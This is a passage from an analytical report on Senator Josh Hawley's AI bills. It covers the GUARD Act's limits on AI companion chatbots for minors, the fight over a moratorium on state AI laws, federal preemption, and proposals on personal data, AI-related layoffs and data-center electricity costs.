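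The act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg saw this as a fairness problem, because a company might have to pay for something it did before the rules existed. The provision would help Doe, who filed the existing suit too early for the act to cover it but might be able to bring a new one.

The AI LEAD Act also defines an AI system very broadly, to cover software that uses algorithms to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include a route planner and perhaps a spreadsheet. The harms it covers include financial loss and emotional distress, so the bill reaches far beyond chatbots and children. Cruz's earlier complaint about trial lawyers fits this bill better than S. 1993, because this bill creates new legal claims.

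In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argued that lawsuits would make companies design for safety and that the companies could keep innovating "responsibly". The Transparency Coalition said in a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that similar laws had covered everything from car brakes to aspirin for more than 120 years. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* tracking page lists only one step after the bill's introduction, its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

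### The GUARD Act, before and after committee

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, S. 3062, on October 28, 2025. It would forbid companies to provide AI companions to anyone under 18, whereas the AI LEAD Act would make them pay for harm. The GUARD Act gives parents no right to sue, but the US attorney general could seek fines, and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop violations. The ban is narrower than Hawley's 2023 principles, which would have kept companies from deploying any generative AI to children, but it was part of a bill with penalties.

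The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both the original text and the version that the Judiciary Committee approved. Hawley proposed the replacement text in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). Both versions define a chatbot as a service or application that accepts open-ended input and generates responses its makers have not fully determined in advance. They exclude software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. An airline's booking assistant would probably be excluded.

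| | Introduced, October 2025 | Approved, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | A chatbot with human-like responses, designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows lasting affection, engages with emotional disclosures, or keeps a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
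| Accounts and age checks | Every chatbot | AI companions only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual content offense | Offering a chatbot that risks drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct or provides them with sexual material |
| Self-harm and violence offense | Offering a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence by anyone | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit such acts or homicide |
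| Maximum fine | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

The two offenses cover all chatbots, not just companion chatbots, but apply only to anyone who knows what the chatbot does or recklessly disregards it. Neither carries a prison sentence.

Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and recheck their ages periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The approved version would let companies rely on a verified ID, on age information that a bank, app store or phone's operating system had already taken from such an ID, or on other commercially reasonable methods.

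All chatbots would also have to disclose that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and none could claim to be human or a licensed professional. The committee kept the repeated disclosures about professional services but dropped the half-hourly notice that the chatbot is not human. A teenager in a long conversation might therefore be told only once that the chatbot is not human, although Prinstein had asked for persistent reminders.

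Hawley's changes narrowed the bill considerably but raised the fines for breaking it. The original would have required adults to verify their age before asking a chatbot for a recipe. The committee limited that requirement to AI companions, though Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, still described the original requirement as part of the bill after the vote.

### A friendly homework tutor

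Suppose a company sells a tutoring app in which an owl called Ollie helps 13-year-olds with any school subject. Ollie remembers their names, tells jokes and congratulates them on good marks.

Ollie probably counts as a chatbot under both versions, because schoolwork covers too many topics to be a narrow purpose. Under the original text, the company would have to check every user's age. Ollie's friendly manner might also make it a companion, since the company designed it to simulate interpersonal interaction. In that case, the company could not legally offer the app to the children it was meant to teach.

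Under the approved text, Ollie is a fictional character with a persistent persona, but that alone does not make it a companion. It must also simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". Jokes about fractions probably do not meet that test, but telling a child each afternoon that it had missed her would. The case is harder when a child types that she is stupid and that her father will be furious about her test. Comforting her means engaging with an emotional disclosure, so a cautious company might program Ollie to change the subject. The bill might not apply to a company that sold Ollie only to schools, because the approved version covers chatbots offered publicly to "end consumers".

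A definition based only on a product's stated purpose would not have covered Adam Raine's case, which began with homework. But the approved wording could also cover ChatGPT, because many people confide in it. The bill does not specify whether a general chatbot becomes a companion for every user once it responds to some users' confidences. If it does, OpenAI would have to bar minors from ChatGPT, including a 17-year-old who wants help with chemistry, or build a version for them that avoids emotional conversations.

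### Free speech, privacy and parents

EFF acknowledged that the amendment had fixed some of the original bill's broadest problems. It still thought the definition was vague enough to cover a customer service chatbot that sympathized with an angry customer. It argued that small developers, facing fines of up to $250,000, might block all young users to be safe.

ITIF (2026) raised a more fundamental, constitutional objection, arguing that the ban would probably fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech based on its content. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The bill's findings assert that protecting children from these chatbots is a compelling interest, and the narrower definition should help the bill meet the second requirement. The approved version also has a clause that would save the rest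 of the act if a court struck down part of it.

Blumenthal's reply was weaker. At the September hearing he said that a chatbot was a service sold for profit and not free expression, but this does not settle the question, because newspapers are also sold for profit. At the committee's vote, he warned colleagues that lobbyists would invoke the First Amendment and urged them to listen to the parents, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. He did not explain why the ban would survive a challenge.

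Age checks affect adults too, because companies must check everyone to identify the minors. NetChoice, quoted by Roll Call, warned that stored identity documents would become "honeypots" for criminals. The bill requires encryption, forbids companies to share or sell the data, and limits how long they can keep it. Letting companies rely on a phone's existing age information may also reduce how many new documents they collect. EFF replied that these methods still tie a user to a real identity, and that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank.

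The critics also objected that the bill leaves parents no choice. EFF gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. ITIF noted that the bill has no provision for parental consent. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favored parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms over blanket bans.

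Hawley's best answer was Doe's testimony that her son got past the screen-time limits and parental controls she had set. That is a good reason not to leave safety entirely to parents, but it does not justify preventing a parent who understands the risks from consenting. It also somewhat weakens the case for the bill's age checks, because a boy who can get around his mother's controls may get around those too.

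### From committee to the Senate floor

The committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, with some of the parents watching. Hawley told Fox News that it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Cruz, who had blocked S. 1993, was one of the committee's 22 members, so he must have voted for this bill. It had 20 sponsors when it reached the Senate calendar on May 11, compared with two for S. 1993.

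Hawley pressed John Thune, the Republican majority leader, for an immediate vote and threatened to force one. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since. By early August the Commerce Committee had unanimously approved a separate package that would let parents manage their children's use of chatbots through "family accounts" (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). This gave senators who wanted to protect children from chatbots an alternative to Hawley's ban.

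## State laws, jobs, data and electricity: Hawley's dispute with Republican leaders

By the end of 2025, while Congress had yet to settle bills like the GUARD Act, dozens of states had passed AI laws on subjects including fake nude images, biased algorithms and protection for whistleblowers. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws without first writing federal rules to replace them. Hawley fought these leaders, and later disagreed with many of them about personal data, jobs and electricity.

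### The state-law moratorium of 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, late changes exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. States could probably still have enforced criminal laws on deepfakes, but they could not have enforced civil rules requiring companies to check hiring software for bias.

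The Senate's rules made an outright ban on state AI regulation hard to pass. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd rule keeps provisions with no budgetary purpose out of such bills. Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore replaced the ban with a condition on federal money. Only states that gave up regulating AI for ten years could draw on $500 million for AI infrastructure.

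The amount at stake was disputed. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put the whole $42 billion federal broadband program at risk, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). A committee aide said the condition would also apply to broadband money that the government had not yet committed. But the agency in charge had announced months earlier that it had committed all the program's money, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). If Cantwell was right, a poor rural state could hardly have afforded to refuse the condition.

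Supporters of the state-law moratorium worried about conflicting rules and about China. A company selling hiring software nationally might have to disclose its use of AI in one state, test for discrimination in another and keep different records in a third. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that differing state rules would slow American developers and give the country's adversaries an advantage. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that made the measure their top priority, and that its supporters included the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks.

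Hawley answered by appealing to rights, saying in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*, "I thought we were the party of individual rights." He asked whether people had no right to protect their personal information, or artists their songs and writing. His argument doesn't resolve the complaint about conflicting rules, because rights that vary from state to state are still expensive to comply with. But it does point to the proposal's lack of a national standard. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, one of its main proponents, said he had written it with an eventual standard in mind. Yet the ban would have begun whether or not Congress ever agreed on one, so companies might have gone from 50 sets of rules to hardly any for ten years.

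In early June, Hawley's office confirmed that he was drafting an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision. Later that month, according to The Texas Tribune's sources, he signed a letter opposing it that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sent to John Thune. Hawley also promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to introduce another bill to remove the provision if it survived. After the Senate's parliamentarian let it stay in the budget bill, he told NOTUS he did not know whether enough Republicans would support his amendment.

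### Who defeated it

Blackburn and Cantwell, not Hawley, sponsored the amendment that removed the state-law moratorium. Blackburn had first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including child-protection laws and a Tennessee law against copying musicians' voices with AI. Critics pointed out that states might still have been unable to enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so the exemptions could have been much narrower than they looked.

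On June 30 Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* also named Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins among the senators offering the amendment. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. the next day, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against.

Hawley deserves credit for opposing the measure early, when most Republican senators who spoke to NOTUS were receptive to its aims. But Blackburn's change of mind probably mattered more on the night. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had stood by it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had an obvious reason to say so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the measure, also thought that, hours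 earlier, it had looked likely to survive. Objections from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also put pressure on senators.

The lopsided vote is poor evidence of what senators thought about preemption, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had lost. By October he was again showing interest in a moratorium on state laws, and he had introduced a bill to let companies seek waivers from federal regulations for up to a decade.

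### Would Hawley accept preemption with federal rules?

Republicans next tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking for another. Hawley wrote on X that it was "a terrible provision and should remain OUT".

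Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the commerce secretary to study whether he could withhold rural broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* reported that the order would start work on a lighter national framework and did not seek to override child safety laws or states' rules for their own use of AI.

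An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out, though he added that Congress could, in theory, do so by legislation. Sacks argued that the federal government's power over interstate commerce was enough. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, disagreed, citing a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California regulate its pork industry even though the rules affected farmers elsewhere. The order could still discourage states from regulating AI even if it did not hold up in court. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, told NPR that states would now fear attack by the administration, according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025).

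Trump had also weakened the administration's case about China by recently allowing Nvidia to sell its second-most advanced AI chips there. Michael Sobolik, who studies competition with China at the Hudson Institute, said that large exports might dilute America's most significant advantage. One of Hawley's five principles in 2023 had been to cut off China's access to such chips.

By March 2026 the White House was offering a framework that included federal rules, and Hawley sounded more open to the idea. He said it was new to ask Congress "not just to say no to a bunch of state laws" but to set a federal standard. Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026) described him as echoing Kratsios on combining solid federal regulation with room for states to enforce existing safeguards.

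Hawley does not seem to object to all preemption. His main complaint in 2025 was that Congress would take protections away from people and give them nothing in exchange. It is harder to say how strong federal rules would have to be before he would give up a state law for them. If Congress set a federal standard requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and in return canceled a state law that let parents sue over a chatbot's advice, that would be a bad trade by Hawley's own argument about individual rights.

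Several members of Congress were working on similar trades. Blackburn negotiated over a package that would pair preemption with online safety rules for children, protection for artists and age verification. Her office said the package would not include "blanket preemption", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a plan to override state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

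Three years is much shorter than the ten Cruz wanted, but what the federal rules would require during that time matters more than its length. None of these proposals appears to have become law, so companies still face different rules in different states.

### Bills on data, jobs and power

In July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which took up Hawley's earlier remarks about personal information and artists' work. It would let people sue companies that used their personal data or copyrighted work, including for training AI, without their express prior consent. A company asking for consent would have to disclose which other companies would get the data. AI companies usually answer copyright suits by claiming fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's agreement, and a consent rule would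 leave much less room for that defense. A novelist could sue over the copying itself, without showing that a chatbot had reproduced her book. Consent would be hard to get, because developers train models on text by millions of people, many of whom they could not find. Large platforms could get it far more easily than startups, because they can ask their own users.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he introduced with Mark Warner in November 2025, is much milder. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. No company would have to keep a worker, pay a tax or fund retraining. The figures would depend on employers' own explanations. If a bank installs an AI system for customer service and closes a call center during a recession, its managers could honestly attribute the layoffs to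 either the AI or the recession. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had gone further that September by proposing that leading AI companies contribute to a fund for retraining and higher unemployment payments, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act in February 2026 to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. Newsweek reported that it would require data centers to have their own source of power and to disclose their current and expected use of utilities. If a utility spent $1 billion on a power plant for a new data center, and recovered $600 million from the center and the rest from 500,000 households over 20 years, each household would pay about $40 a year, before interest. Under the act, households might still bear some costs if the center needed the public grid as a backup.

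None of the three bills appears to have passed the Senate, and they take different approaches. The data bill relies on lawsuits, Hawley's first remedy, while the jobs bill would only collect information. The GRID Act would dictate how companies run part of their business, which is closer to the micromanagement he once said he wanted to avoid.

### Hawley's reasons and the split in his party

Hawley gave his fullest explanation of these concerns in speeches to conservatives. At the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. He said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", and that AI was adding to the power of people who were already the most powerful in the world. In excerpts published by his office in *ICYMI* (2025), he cited a chief executive's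 prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He treated this forecast as something the companies openly admitted. Executives who sell AI have reasons to exaggerate its abilities, but if they believe the forecast, it is fair to ask what they propose to do for workers.

In early June 2026, Hawley spoke at a gala for American Compass, a populist conservative think tank. Hours earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before release. Hawley told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of workers, families and small towns, according to *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The Dispatch, in a report that American Compass reprinted in part, said he took care not to criticize Trump. It interpreted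 the speech as an implicit attack on Vice President JD Vance's position on AI and his relationships with Silicon Valley investors.

Republicans were divided over the industry's money as well as its regulation. Trump and his allies welcomed technology billionaires' support, while others in the party distrusted these donors. Trump's supporters were on both sides, since Bannon gave Hawley a platform to oppose the state-law moratorium, and senior staff of both Vance and Marco Rubio attended the gala.

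At the gala, Hawley warned that AI, left to itself, "will choose the appetite" over moral liberty. He was more measured a few days later. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, an article for The Free Press that his office reposted, Hawley (2026) called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill", neither a blessing nor a curse. Taken literally, the two statements are hard to reconcile, because a tool does not choose anything. But in both, Hawley feared that a few companies would decide how to use AI and that everyone else would live with the results.

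In the op-ed, Hawley rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because he thinks people need work for dignity as well as money. He wanted the government to find out what was happening to jobs and to spend money helping workers adapt. His bill with Warner would do the first but would not fund that help.

He opened the article with Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people. Residents had packed a school gymnasium to ask how a $6 billion data center would affect their power bills, water and land values. The council approved the project, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent who was up for reelection. Hawley concluded that binding laws should require companies to supply their own power, protect household rates and safeguard local water, but he did not ask for a halt to construction.

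### The call for a data-center moratorium

Hawley did call for a moratorium on data centers five months later. In September 2026, he had introduced the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, which would deny data centers the tax benefits that Congress created in 2017 for investment in low-income communities. On November 11, he included a moratorium in his post-election list of priorities for Senate Republicans, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. Merino (2026) reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* that he was the first Republican senator to support a federal moratorium.

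His spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". That condition needs more detail. If it meant no increases at all, the pause might never end, because electricity rates also go up when fuel costs more or a storm brings down power lines, and no law about data centers can prevent that. A workable guarantee would cover only the increases that data centers cause, which means deciding how much of a new plant or transmission line a utility built for them.

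The GRID Act was already nine months old when voters supported limits on data centers in several ballot measures that month. Hawley had certainly noticed the votes, and the timing suggests he may have been following them, but they explain his choice of remedy better than they explain his interest in the subject.

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that Hawley had found a real problem but that a national halt was "a blunt and economically costly response". He preferred to make developers pay the extra costs they create. The GRID Act has much the same aim, so Hasan in effect prefers Hawley's earlier bill to his new proposal. A halt would also stop a project whose owner had already agreed to build its own power plant and pay for its own water supply. But it would give companies that want to build a reason to press Congress for the guarantees, a reason the GRID Act had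 not given them.

Other Republicans preferred narrower measures. Roger Marshall of Kansas had said in July that he would support local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio proposed a bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers require. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, which Trump said he would have signed. The House had overwhelmingly passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider making data centers cover their electricity costs, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Regulators could still reject the idea under that bill. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed to a pause a week after Hawley's post.

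Hawley's support for a national data-center moratorium is also in tension with his defense of state laws, because the moratorium would stop construction even in states and towns that wanted it. In 2025 he had opposed a federal law that would have kept states from restricting AI companies. The two positions are consistent if his aim is to protect people from the companies, but not if it is to let states decide for themselves.

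Hawley does not appear to have turned the idea into a bill. A week after his post, his office's *Big Tech* page listed the tax bill and the AI Agent Accountability Act among his latest announcements, but no data-center moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had introduced a moratorium bill in March with a different purpose. They wanted construction to stop while Congress wrote rules for AI itself, whereas Hawley's office would lift the pause in return for a law on electricity rates alone.
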